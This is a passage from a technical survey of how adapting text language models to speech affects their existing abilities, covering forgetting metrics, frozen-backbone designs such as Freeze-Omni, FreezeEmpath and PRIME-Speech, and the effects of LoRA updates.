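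| Written test | Original model (%) | C-Gate (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 71.35 | 59.33 | −12.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 73.35 | 69.14 | −4.2 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 64.30 | 66.56 | +2.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), any answer format | 69.45 | 69.52 | +0.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), required format | 8.11 | 68.69 | +60.6 |

After speech training, C-Gate scored slightly higher on HellaSwag but passed 65 fewer of the 541 prompts in IFEval. HellaSwag alone would have missed this decline because it only checks which of several given endings to a passage the model assigns the highest probability. IFEval requires the model to write an answer in a requested form.

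The 60-point gain in mathematics comes from the strict scoring rule, which counts an answer only if it follows four hash marks. The original model rarely wrote them, while C-Gate had learned to do so from GSM8K examples in its training data. C-Gate's average change over the four tests is +11.7 points under the strict rule and −3.5 under the flexible one. Because C-Gate trained on GSM8K examples and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its mathematics and knowledge scores may understate what it lost on unfamiliar questions.

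Formatting can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a text model specialized for programming might answer a question about an American president and then keep writing code, which made the answer hard for the scoring program to extract. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Averages tend to hide a severe drop in one ability. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) therefore records the worst change in any tested ability for each training run.

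### Perplexity and special tokens

Perplexity seems to avoid the problem of answer formats, since the model only has to predict ordinary text. For $N$ tokens to which the model gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big).$$

Speech adaptation can distort this measure by adding tokens to the vocabulary. The streaming recognizers in *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* need a token that means "wait for more sound", and one baseline has another that marks the start of a word. If such tokens take a share $s_i$ of the probability at position $i$, the ordinary tokens have only $1-s_i$ to divide among them. Perplexity over the whole vocabulary then exceeds perplexity over text tokens alone by the factor

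$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{all}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{text}}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1-s_i)\Big).$$

The share averages 78 percent in the baseline with only the waiting token. If it were 78 percent at every position, perplexity would rise by a factor of about 4.5. On Japanese text, perplexity rose by a factor of 13, because the share varies and the positions where it approaches 100 percent contribute most of the sum.

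The distortion changed the comparison between models. Over the whole vocabulary, perplexity was 3.1 million for the waiting-token baseline, 1.9 million for the baseline with both special tokens, and 239,000 for the proposed model, which handles waiting separately. Over text tokens alone, the figures were 241,000, 329,000 and 239,000. The proposed model's thirteenfold advantage over the waiting-token baseline shrank to less than 1 percent, and the waiting-token baseline now had a lower perplexity than the other baseline. The original language model's perplexity was 440, so even after the correction, all three recognizers' perplexities were more than 500 times as high.

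### Losses that gains conceal

Comparing accuracy before and after training shows only the net change. Suppose a model has to meet 20 requirements, first with written prompts and then with spoken ones.

| | Met when hearing | Missed when hearing |
|---|---|---|
| **Met when reading** | 12 | 3 |
| **Missed when reading** | 2 | 3 |

The model meets 15 requirements when reading and 14 when hearing, so its score falls from 75 to 70 percent. But when hearing, it fails 3 of the 15 it met when reading, a loss of 20 percent, and meets 2 that it had failed. Measuring this loss requires comparing the results item by item, because the 2 gains offset most of it in the overall score.

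*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) applies this method to 354 conversations in ten languages. The conversations include 1,404 requirements per language, such as remembering a detail from an earlier turn or accounting for a correction. A judge model marks whether the tested model's response meets each requirement, once when the tested model reads the user's turns and once when it hears them.

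Of 14,036 requirements across all the languages, Qwen3.8 Omni met 762 only when given the transcript and 674 only when given speech. Its net loss was 0.6 points, but with speech it failed 6.3 percent of the requirements it had met with the transcript. Its predecessor, Qwen3.5 Omni, had a net loss of 0.7 points but failed 10.1 percent. The two models therefore look almost equally consistent by net loss, even though Qwen3.8 kept more of its successes. Some of Qwen3.8's losses were also concentrated, as in Vietnamese, where only 78 percent of its successes on memory requirements carried over to speech, compared with 93 percent in Chinese.

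This benchmark compares one model's answers to transcripts with its answers to speech, so it doesn't measure forgetting. The same counting can measure forgetting if a backbone and the speech model built from it answer the same written questions. If $L$ of the $N$ answers change from right to wrong and $G$ change from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $100(G-L)/N$ points. The share of the backbone's correct answers that the speech model loses is $L$ divided by the number the backbone got right, which can't be calculated from the two models' accuracy scores alone.

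This kind of turnover can continue after accuracy stops changing. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked an image-and-text model during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Accuracy leveled off after about 100 steps, but the number of questions the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

Some changes are just luck, especially on multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many right-to-wrong changes to expect from guessing. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after it, their estimate is

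$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1).$$

When accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent, the formula estimates that the model guessed 2 percent of all questions correctly before training and got them wrong afterward. This share is subtracted from the observed losses. The formula assumes that a lucky guess before training is no more likely than any other answer to be wrong afterward. If the model still has to guess on those questions, it will be wrong three times in four, and the estimate rises to 5 percent.

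Open-ended answers have a similar problem. A model may meet a borderline requirement on one run and miss it on the next, and the judge may also be inconsistent. Either would produce roughly balanced gains and losses like those of Qwen3.8 Omni. The benchmark's confidence intervals account for the choice of conversations but not for this randomness, so speech may not be the cause of some of the 762 losses. Repeating the transcript test would show how many results change when the input stays the same.

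### A short protocol

1. Use the exact model from which speech training started as the reference. If it had no instruction tuning, test only the abilities it already had.
2. Give the backbone and the adapted model the same written prompts without audio, using the same template, decoding settings and scoring rules. Read a sample of answers to check that the scoring program recognizes correct ones.
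3. Give the adapted model spoken versions of those prompts. Run the backbone on transcripts of the recordings as well, to see how much wording and recognition errors affect the score.
4. Report knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and refusal separately, and flag any test that overlaps with the speech training data.
5. Count the answers lost and gained as well as the net change, and run the backbone twice to estimate how many answers change by chance.
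6. Calculate perplexity over the backbone's original vocabulary, and report separately how much probability goes to added tokens.

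## Leaving the text model's weights frozen

A frozen backbone is a text model whose original weights stay fixed during speech adaptation. Developers train only the parts they add around it, such as an encoder, an adapter and a speech decoder. The model's behavior on text can still change with its original weights frozen, and even if it doesn't, the model may do badly on speech.

### What freezing guarantees

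The argument for freezing has four steps:

1. Training leaves every original weight as it was.
2. A typed prompt takes the same path as before. It passes through the original word vectors, layers and output vocabulary, and through nothing else.
3. The model therefore responds to typed prompts exactly as the backbone did.
4. Because the backbone still has its knowledge and skills, the model also has them when the prompt is spoken.

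The first step is a setting in the training program, and the second is a property of the design that anyone with the code can check. Together they imply the third. So $P_\theta(\cdot\mid w)=Q_\phi(\cdot\mid w)$ for every typed passage $w$, and forgetting $F$ is exactly zero. This conclusion doesn't depend on benchmark results, though a benchmark can catch a programming mistake.

The second step needs its own check, because it doesn't follow from the first. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trained correction, the product of two much smaller matrices:

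$$y = Wx + BAx.$$

Typed prompts also go through the correction unless the developer switches it off. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* trained a text model with 1.7 billion parameters on speech recognition with such a correction. The model's average accuracy on eight text benchmarks fell from 69.0 to 33.4 percent, although its original weights had not changed. Adding speech tokens to the output vocabulary can also change text behavior, because they take probability away from ordinary words.

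Freezing the backbone doesn't guarantee the fourth step. The backbone computes the same function as before, but speech gives it vectors that did not occur in its training. Its answer depends on whether those vectors affect it as the written words would.

When $F$ is zero, the adapted model and the backbone make the same predictions on text. Misalignment then equals the distance between the backbone's predictions on text and the adapted model's predictions on speech, which is what the distillation loss measures. In the earlier example about Nairobi, freezing would raise the adapted model's probability of "yes" on text from 0.8 back to 0.9, so forgetting would drop to zero. If its probability on speech stayed at 0.4, misalignment would rise from 0.335 to 0.551, and its answers to spoken questions would not improve.

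The guarantee also covers only prompts that are entirely text. When a typed instruction follows a recording, the frozen layers process the instruction in the context of the speech vectors, so the response may differ from the one the backbone would produce if a transcript replaced the recording.

### Training around a fixed model

A frozen backbone is still used in training. The program runs a recording through the encoder, the adapter and the backbone, compares the output with the desired answer, and works backward through the fixed layers to find how the adapter's vectors should change. It then updates only the new parts. Over many examples, these parts learn to produce vectors that the backbone already responds to correctly.

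Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Freeze-Omni*, kept the weights of Qwen2-7B-Instruct frozen. They first trained an encoder with about 350 million parameters as a speech recognizer, on 110,000 hours of Chinese and English. Next they connected it to the text model through an adapter, and trained the encoder and adapter until the text model could transcribe speech. The system had not yet learned to answer the questions it transcribed. For the last stage, the team took 60,000 written conversations, had the text model write new answers, and synthesized speech for the questions. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a prompt embedding, a set of vectors placed before each question that steers the text model to answer it instead of transcribing it. They also trained a small layer to predict when the user has finished speaking.

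Freeze-Omni's speech decoder, which has about 120 million parameters, was trained separately. It first learned to turn the backbone's word vectors into speech tokens, using about 3,000 hours of synthetic speech. The team then added a component that also reads the backbone's hidden states. At the loosest sampling setting tested, this reduced character errors in the generated speech from 5.03 to 3.71 percent. Adding two layers between the word vectors and the decoder reduced them further, to 1.99 percent.

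The table compares the percentage of spoken questions that Freeze-Omni answered correctly with the percentage its backbone answered correctly when given the same questions in writing. The team scored the answers from the text output.

| Question set | Backbone, typed | Freeze-Omni, spoken | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 45.13 | 44.73 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA Questions | 77.67 | 72.00 | 5.67 |
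| TriviaQA | 63.93 | 53.88 | 10.05 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is equally intelligent in speech and text. The first row supports this, but the last row doesn't, where the model's TriviaQA score was about a sixth lower than the backbone's. The drop can't be forgetting, since the text path is intact. Trivia questions contain many names, and mishearing them may explain part of it. The losses are still much smaller than those of Moshi, whose developers retrained the language model itself. Moshi scored 22.8 percent on TriviaQA in speech, compared with 56.4 percent for its backbone in text.

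Freeze-Omni's encoder learned only from transcripts, so its training didn't reward it for passing on a speaker's mood. The team lists emotion understanding as future work. Hong, Zhou and Feng (2026) addressed this in *FreezeEmpath* with a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They reasoned that a text model can already write a sympathetic reply if told how the user feels, so the new parts only have to supply that information in a form the model can use.

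FreezeEmpath therefore sends words and emotion to the backbone separately. A speech adapter converts the encoder's output into a sequence of vectors $S$ for the words. An emotion extractor takes a weighted average over all the encoder's layers, picks out the most relevant moments of the recording, and condenses them into a single vector $E$. The backbone receives

$$[S,\ F_1,\ E,\ F_2],$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the ordinary vectors for a few connecting words. The emotion vector thus sits where a written word such as "sad" would go.

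The adapter learned from spoken instructions, with the backbone's answers to the written versions as targets. The emotion extractor first learned to recognize emotions from about 110,000 labeled recordings. Hong's team had no recordings of emotional instructions for the next stage, which required examples of sympathetic replies, so they assigned emotions to neutral instructions at random and asked the frozen backbone to reply as if the user felt that way. During this stage, they paired the words from one recording with an emotion vector from another. Skipping it raised emotion recognition from 70.1 to 71.8 percent but lowered the empathy score from 7.63 to 6.64, so an extractor that recognizes emotions well doesn't automatically help the backbone respond to them.

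The team replaced FreezeEmpath's learned inputs with text, one at a time, to find where the remaining errors came from. GPT-4o scored the replies for quality and empathy.

| Input to the frozen backbone | Quality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Speech vectors and emotion vector | 8.76 | 7.63 |
| Transcript and emotion vector | 8.74 | 7.67 |
| Transcript and correct emotion label | 8.79 | 8.21 |
| Transcript and random emotion label | 7.88 | 6.03 |

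Replacing the speech vectors with a transcript made almost no difference, so the adapter conveyed the words about as well as text would. Replacing the emotion vector with the correct label raised the empathy score by about half a point, so the extractor's mistakes about emotion had made the backbone's replies less sympathetic.

On the three question sets from the Freeze-Omni table, FreezeEmpath averaged 57.8 percent with text answers and 53.5 percent with spoken ones. LLaMA-Omni2, which has the same structure for turning speech into text, averaged 49.4 and 45.1 percent. Hong and colleagues credit freezing for the difference. The comparison suggests that freezing helps, but FreezeEmpath was also trained on its backbone's own answers, which may have helped independently.

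### Adding a voice to a model that can already hear

Freezing the backbone preserves whatever it can already do, which may include understanding speech. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation*, started from Phi-4-MM-7B, a Microsoft model that already took speech as input and answered in text. Their system, PRIME-Speech, adds spoken output and leaves everything else fixed, including the speech encoder. The fourth step of the argument holds here for text answers to spoken questions, because the backbone could already produce them. The experiment can't show whether Phi-4-MM-7B lost any text ability when it was first trained on speech.

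PRIME-Speech splits the computation about two thirds of the way up the backbone. The hidden state there continues through the remaining layers, which choose the next word. It also goes to a new decoder with ten layers and about 2 billion parameters, which chooses speech tokens. At step $s$ the new decoder receives

$$h_s^{\text{mix}} = h_s^{\text{mid}} + e_{s-1}^{\text{text}} + r_{s-1}^{\text{audio}},$$

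the sum of the backbone's state, the vector for the previous word, and the average of the vectors for the latest speech tokens. The backbone's text layers never receive anything back from this decoder, so learning to speak can't alter the words they choose. Speech can also start before the written answer is complete.

Hu and colleagues compared PRIME-Speech with two earlier designs, which they trained on the same data but with LoRA updates to the backbone. The table includes the earlier design that did better on most of these tests. All questions were spoken, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

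| Test | Backbone, text answers | PRIME-Speech, text answers | PRIME-Speech, spoken answers | LoRA design, text answers | LoRA design, spoken answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Questions | 78.67 | 79.00 | 74.42 | 70.00 | 66.33 |
| TriviaQA | 47.07 | 46.98 | 44.54 | 45.81 | 43.76 |
| Web Questions | 42.18 | 42.04 | 40.18 | 40.51 | 39.18 |
| BigBench-Audio (reasoning) | 66.5 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 53.75 | 53.25 |

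The LoRA design lost nearly 13 points on reasoning but less than 2 on the two harder sets of factual questions. PRIME-Speech scored another 2 to 5 points lower when it answered in speech rather than text. Because the designs also generate speech differently, freezing may not explain the whole difference between them.

PRIME-Speech and its backbone got slightly different scores for their text answers, although they use the same weights and the same text path. On one set of 28 conversations, PRIME-Speech scored 80.45 percent and the backbone 79.33, a difference of two turns out of 179. Such differences can only come from how the evaluators ran the models, so they give a rough idea of how much noise to expect in tests where the weights or text path did change.

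The same conversations also show how badly the new parts can fail while the frozen ones work normally. The decoder keeps a memory of recent audio, which Hu's team clears after every turn. When they left it in place, the accuracy of spoken answers fell from 93 percent in the first turn to 39 percent in the third and zero from the fifth onward, compared with 73 percent from the fifth onward when they cleared it. Both versions kept the same text memory of the conversation.

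The large decoder also slows speech generation. Generating one speech token at a time took slightly longer than the resulting audio lasted. Predicting four tokens at once cut the time to about 30 percent of the audio's length and left accuracy nearly unchanged.

### New layers in a frozen model

The systems described so far add most of their new parameters before or after the text path. Another approach adds them inside the backbone, where they can change how the model processes speech at every level. The guarantee that text abilities stay unchanged then depends on whether typed prompts also pass through the new parameters.

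By default, the layers that multimodal depth up-scaling adds to a text model change how it processes text as well as speech. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* inserted six new layers among the 24 of SmolLM2-1.7B and trained them on 48,000 hours of English speech recognition. Each layer adds its output to the vectors passing through it. The paper set the final matrices in each new layer to zero, so at first the layer added nothing and the enlarged model behaved exactly like the original. As training changed those matrices, the new layers began to alter the vectors for both speech and text.

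A developer can restore the original model's text behavior exactly by skipping the new layers and removing the speech tokens from the output vocabulary. The model can't use its speech training in that state, so the program that runs it has to include the new layers for recordings and skip them for typed prompts.

The team also tested the model with the layers left in for all inputs. The original model averaged 69.0 percent on the eight written benchmarks. The team measured word error rates on the clean recordings and the harder recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of English books read aloud.

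| Training method | Change in text accuracy (points) | Word errors, clean (%) | Word errors, harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original weights | −32.6 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| LoRA, left on | −35.7 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| New layers, spread through the model | −8.3 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| New layers, upper half only | −2.7 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| New speech-specific layers, spread through the model | −6.8 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

Spreading out the speech-specific layers gave better speech recognition than concentrating them in the upper half of the model, but it disrupted the model's text abilities more. These layers have an extra branch that detects short patterns in sound. Text skips that branch but still passes through the rest of each layer, so the damage to text abilities is reduced but not eliminated.

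The layers learned only to transcribe, but the model could still follow instructions about spoken input. Given a spoken sentence and a few worked examples, it translated the sentence into French, simplified it and summarized it. The version with all its weights retrained produced only repeated words. The demonstration used only one sentence, so it is weak evidence about instruction following in general.

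*MOSS-Speech* (2025), from the OpenMOSS team in Shanghai, adds speech layers alongside the text model's existing ones. Speech and text share the first 32 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, and speech has its own copy of the last four. The team chose this split after finding, in a 28-layer model, that the vectors for spoken and written versions of a sentence grew more alike in the lower layers and less alike near the end. In the first stage of pre-training, they froze the whole text model and trained only the speech layers, the speech token vectors and the speech output. Typed text used none of these, so the model's handling of it did not change during this stage.

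In the second stage the team unfroze the shared layers, so the guarantee no longer applied, and they added ordinary text to the training data to protect the model's language ability. The term "frozen pre-training" therefore doesn't mean that the backbone stayed frozen throughout training.

### Corrections that switch off for text

LoRA can keep the guarantee if the model uses it only for speech. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes such a model, Phi-4-Multimodal, built on the frozen text model Phi-4-Mini. Each layer computes

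$$y = Wx + s\,BAx,$$

with $s=1$ when the prompt contains speech and $s=0$ when it is only text. (A separate correction handles images.) The speech correction applies to all the attention and feed-forward layers and has 460 million parameters, about an eighth as many as the 3.8-billion-parameter backbone. The encoder and its adapter add another 460 million.

Microsoft first trained the encoder and adapter on about 2 million hours of transcribed speech while the language model stayed frozen. The resulting model could only transcribe. The team then trained the adapter and the speech correction on about 100 million examples of transcription, translation, question answering, summarization and other audio tasks.

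With the correction off, typed prompts follow the original path, and the report states that performance on pure text remains unchanged. Its own safety tests raise some doubt about this. On typed prompts, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 26.4 percent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 20.8 percent for Phi-4-Mini. Its rate of harmful responses averaged 5.06 percent across eight languages, compared with 3.91 percent for Phi-4-Mini, and was higher in every language. The harmful-response tests used conversations simulated by GPT-4o, so some variation is normal, but an increase in all eight languages is odd if the evaluators ran the same text weights with the correction off. They may have left a correction on, or the two released models may differ in some other way. A developer who relies on text performance being unchanged should compare the two models' outputs on identical typed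 prompts with random sampling turned off.

Phi-4-Multimodal ranked first on a public leaderboard for English speech recognition in January 2025, with a word error rate of 6.14 percent, but it did less well on knowledge. It scored 54.25 percent on spoken English questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, while Phi-4-Mini scored 67.3 percent on the written MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large for a model that still has all its text weights. Phi-4-Multimodal's average over eight spoken languages was only 38.5 percent. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* suggests that the training data favored casual conversation over questions of knowledge and reasoning.

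### Separate experts for speech and text

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *DeepTalk* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used this structure to keep speech and text apart in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

After an initial round of speech training, they measured how often each expert handled speech tokens, $E^A$, and text tokens, $E^T$. They then chose as speech experts the ones with the highest values of

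$$E^A\,(1-E^T),$$

that is, those that did much work on speech and little on text. Six experts became speech experts, 58 remained text experts, and two served both. The team trained the speech experts on spoken conversations and the text experts on written instructions, with the router fixed. Finally they trained all the experts and the router together.

This design reduces interference, but the backbone isn't frozen. The speech experts are parts of the original text model that now process speech. Typed prompts pass through retrained text experts, and a retrained router determines where each token goes. None of the argument for freezing applies, so only measurement can show which text abilities the model kept.

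DeepTalk's average on twelve written benchmarks fell from 53.06 to 50.17, a relative loss of 5.4 percent, compared with 44 percent for GLM-4-Voice. DeepTalk's loss was uneven. Its score barely changed on one Chinese knowledge test but fell from 59.7 to 55.4 percent on school mathematics. On spoken questions, DeepTalk averaged 46.9 percent when it answered in text and 36.8 percent when it answered in speech, compared with 45.3 and 31.0 percent for GLM-4-Voice.

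It is hard to know how much of this is due to the experts, because DeepTalk's training also included written mathematics and general instructions, which could have protected its text ability on their own. Shao and colleagues tested one alternative, adding six new speech experts instead of converting old ones. That model averaged only 31.1 percent on spoken questions with text answers, which they attribute to the extra experts disrupting the router's original choices. New experts therefore aren't necessarily safer than converted ones if the router has to divide tokens between new and old experts.

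### Does freezing hold speech back?

The main objection to freezing is that a model can't learn speech well if most of its weights can't change. The starkest evidence is VoiceTextBlender's frozen variant, which scored 0.028 on one set of spoken questions, against 0.828 for the main model. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026), which kept its Qwen3 backbones frozen, also acknowledges that this may limit performance and that training the backbone could narrow the gap to fully trained systems. MOSS-Speech's developers unfroze the shared layers even though they had about 4 million hours of speech for training the new parts. They tried three ways of unfreezing and got similar results, but none kept the shared layers frozen throughout.

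Phi-4-Multimodal could only transcribe until its developers added LoRA, but this does little to support the objection because its first training stage had taught it only transcription. Freeze-Omni could also only transcribe at first, and it learned to answer questions with a prompt embedding and 60,000 conversations, without any change to the backbone. A frozen model's abilities evidently depend a good deal on the examples used to train the parts around it. Freeze-Omni and FreezeEmpath both learned from answers generated by their own backbones, as did the speech models built with ALARM and DeSTA.

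For understanding speech, FreezeEmpath's results are the strongest evidence so far against the objection. It averaged 57.8 percent on spoken questions, about the same as Kimi-Audio (57.5) and Fun-Audio-Chat (57.1), which were trained on far more speech. It also recognized emotions more accurately than the other models in the comparison, averaging 70.1 percent over six test sets, with BLSP-Emo next at 63.3. Hong's team attributes this lead mainly to the larger amount of emotion data. The lead still counts against the objection, because the new parts learned from the extra data while the backbone stayed frozen.

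For spoken output, PRIME-Speech outperformed both designs with LoRA updates on nearly every test of accuracy. However, Phi-4-MM-7B had already learned to process speech input in earlier training, so this result doesn't show that a frozen text-only backbone could support both speech input and output. Depth up-scaling is closer to a direct test for speech recognition. Its speech-specific layers matched full retraining on clean recordings and slightly beat it on harder ones, with 60 percent fewer trainable parameters. The original weights stayed fixed, but the new layers could change the model's vectors at many depths, which an adapter at the input can't do.

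The objection is harder to answer for aspects of speech that have no obvious written equivalent. FreezeEmpath can place an emotion vector where the word "sad" would go because its backbone can already respond to sadness. Its emotion training used only five categories, and the team leaves other cues, such as the speaker's age, to future work. A backbone trained only on text may not have learned to respond to a half-suppressed laugh or a meaningful pause. PRIME-Speech's developers chose the layer that feeds its decoder partly because that layer carries rich information about the voice, but they mainly tested whether the words were right, with one automatic score for naturalness. They don't claim that freezing produces more expressive speech.

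## Small and low-rank weight updates

Many developers let the backbone change during speech adaptation but try to keep the changes small. The usual method is LoRA, which adds a trained correction to a fixed weight matrix $W$. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, give the full formula, with a scaling factor:

$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input vector and $y$ is its output vector. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank, and $B$ expands them into a full-length vector. The correction can therefore respond to at most $r$ independent directions in the input. The factor $\alpha/r$ scales the correction. Training starts with every entry of $B$ at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the backbone.

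A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ have $4096\times 32 = 131{,}072$ entries each, so LoRA trains 262,144 numbers, 1.6 percent as many as in the full matrix.

### What a low rank does not limit

LoRA trains few parameters, but it can still change the weights a lot, and even a small change to the weights can have a large effect on the model's behavior.

The 262,144 trained numbers can be any size. Doubling every entry of $B$ doubles the correction without changing the rank or the parameter count. Multiplying $B$ by $A$ produces a full-size matrix, so the correction can alter all 16.8 million weights.

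A small change in the weights can also have a large effect. Suppose $W$ has random entries with a typical size of 1/64. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is then about 64, and it turns an input of length 1 into an output of length about 1. Now add the rank-one correction $\Delta W = uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. The correction's overall size is 1, or 1.6 percent of $W$'s. Its effect on an input $x$ is

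$$\Delta W\,x = (v\cdot x)\,u.$$

The output does not change if $x$ is at right angles to $v$, but if $x$ points along $v$, the change is as long as the original output. Spreading the same total change randomly over the whole matrix would alter a typical output by only about 1/64 of its length. The effect on text depends on how often the backbone's text vectors point along $v$. If they often do, a 1.6 percent change can disrupt much of what the layer does, while a far larger change in a direction that text never uses would do no harm.

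Experiments on text models show the same thing. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, varied the strength of finished LoRA corrections, including a rank-256 correction they had trained on mathematics for Llama 3.1 8B. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 6.3 at half the trained strength, 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at four times. The rank and the number of trained parameters did not change.

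Shuttleworth's team had already found a likely mechanism for forgetting. Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, called singular vectors, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, mostly adjusted the existing top directions. LoRA often added a new direction near the top, unlike any of the originals, which the team calls an intruder dimension. Weakening the intruder dimensions after training restored much of the model's ability to predict the kind of text it was originally trained on and barely affected its performance on the new task. Because the team changed the intruder dimensions directly, this is good evidence that these dimensions cause forgetting.

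Xie and Alanwar derived a formula for the threshold strength at which an intruder should appear in each layer, and it was right to within a factor of two in 82 percent of layers. When they held the total size of the change equal, layers above their threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) also reports signs of abrupt transitions in a simplified mathematical model of attention, one as the correction grows and another as the network gets deeper.

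LoRA still often forgets less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that after training on 20 billion tokens of code, a text model scored 61.7 percent on general tests with rank-256 LoRA and 54.5 percent with full fine-tuning. After similar training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 61.6 and 61.3 percent. Shuttleworth and colleagues found settings of $\alpha$ and the learning rate at which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, even though both reached nearly the same accuracy on the new task.

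### A theory of why LoRA may forget less

Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, offer a mathematical account of LoRA's advantage. They study a single-layer classifier that learns one set of examples and then learns a second set through LoRA. They measure its performance by the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, divided by the overall size of the weights.

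The central assumption is that old and new examples are at right angles to each other, or nearly so. In the exact case, the correction has no effect on old examples, just as $uv^\top$ has none on inputs at right angles to $v$. Their scores stay the same, and their margin shrinks only because the total weights have grown. If the original weights have size $\rho$ and the correction has size $\Theta$, the share of the old margin lost is

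$$1-\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\Theta^2+\rho^2}}.$$

With $\rho = 10$, a correction of size 1 reduces the margin by 0.5 percent, and one of size 10 reduces it by 29 percent. The classifier still gets every old example right in both cases. A stronger penalty on large entries in $B$ and $A$ makes $\Theta$ smaller, which reduces forgetting but also the margin on the new examples. Above a certain penalty, the best correction is zero, so the classifier learns nothing from the new examples.

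This theory explains the benefit of a small correction better than the benefit of a low-rank one. It requires the rank to be at least the number of classes in the new data, which is high enough to represent the best solution. Its main assumption is also doubtful for speech. A speech language model uses what it learned from text to answer spoken questions, so its speech vectors need to resemble text vectors somewhere in the network. The middle layers of the speech model that Sternberg and colleagues decoded work largely in text tokens, so a correction that acts on speech there is likely to act on text too. Xu's team found that their predictions held up well on image and text classification, but did not test them on speech.

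### Which layers speech training disturbs

Wang and colleagues scored the importance of each weight in the speech model LLaMA-Omni. They multiplied the weight by the slope of the error with respect to it and ignored the sign, so a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01. Deleting the lowest-scoring 3 percent of weights in the 8-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity on text only from 3.12 to 3.19, so the score identifies dispensable weights as well as vital ones.

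They then added up the scores within each layer. Before speech training, the weights most important for text were in the later-middle layers of the 1-billion-parameter model and the earlier-middle layers of the 8-billion one. After full fine-tuning on spoken questions, the smaller model's highest scores had moved to much earlier layers. The larger model kept roughly the same pattern, but its scores were lower in every layer. That drop doesn't necessarily mean the model lost knowledge, because the team calculated the scores on part of the training data, and the slopes tend to shrink as a model fits its training data.

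One of the two gentler methods they tried was to give each layer its own learning rate, which controls how far its weights move at each step. Layers that matter more for text move more slowly. If $I_i$ is the total importance of layer $i$, its learning rate is the normal rate multiplied by

$$c_i = 1-\lambda\,\frac{I_i-I_{\min}}{I_{\max}-I_{\min}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.4.$$

Suppose a model has three layers with importance totals of 20, 35 and 60.

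| Layer | Importance | Position between lowest and highest | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 35 | 15/40 = 0.375 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 60 | 1 | 0.60 |

Even the most important layer learns at 60 percent of the normal rate, so the rule slows damage but doesn't limit the total. It also slows learning equally for every weight in a layer, including the unimportant ones.

The other method was LoRA, with rank $r = 16$ for the larger model and a scaling factor of $\alpha/r = 2$. The table shows the larger model's accuracy in percent. All answers were text.

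| Training method | LLaMA Questions, typed | LLaMA Questions, spoken | Web Questions, typed | Web Questions, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original backbone) | 84.7 | – | 58.7 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.0 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 38.7 |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 81.3 | 73.3 | 57.6 | 39.6 |
| LoRA | 81.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 42.9 |

Both methods beat full fine-tuning on every test, but most of the text loss usually remained. Full fine-tuning lost 4.7 points on LLaMA Questions and 3 on Web Questions, and LoRA recovered 1 point on each. LLaMA Questions has only 300 items, so 1 point is three questions. LoRA's gains on spoken questions were larger, at 3.0 and 4.2 points. The smaller model showed a similar pattern.

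Wang and colleagues conclude that keeping text ability is essential for understanding speech. The table only partly supports this, since layer-wise learning rates kept more text ability than LoRA but did worse on spoken questions. They attribute the difference to the slower layers adapting less to speech.

They also argue that LoRA suits language models because the important weights cluster in certain rows and columns of each matrix, and so do LoRA's changes. LoRA's changes cluster partly because they are low-rank. In a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so large entries fall in the same rows and columns. Even if the two patterns did coincide, that would be a poor reason to expect LoRA to preserve text abilities, because it would be concentrating its changes on the weights that text depends on most. This could, however,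 help the model learn quickly.

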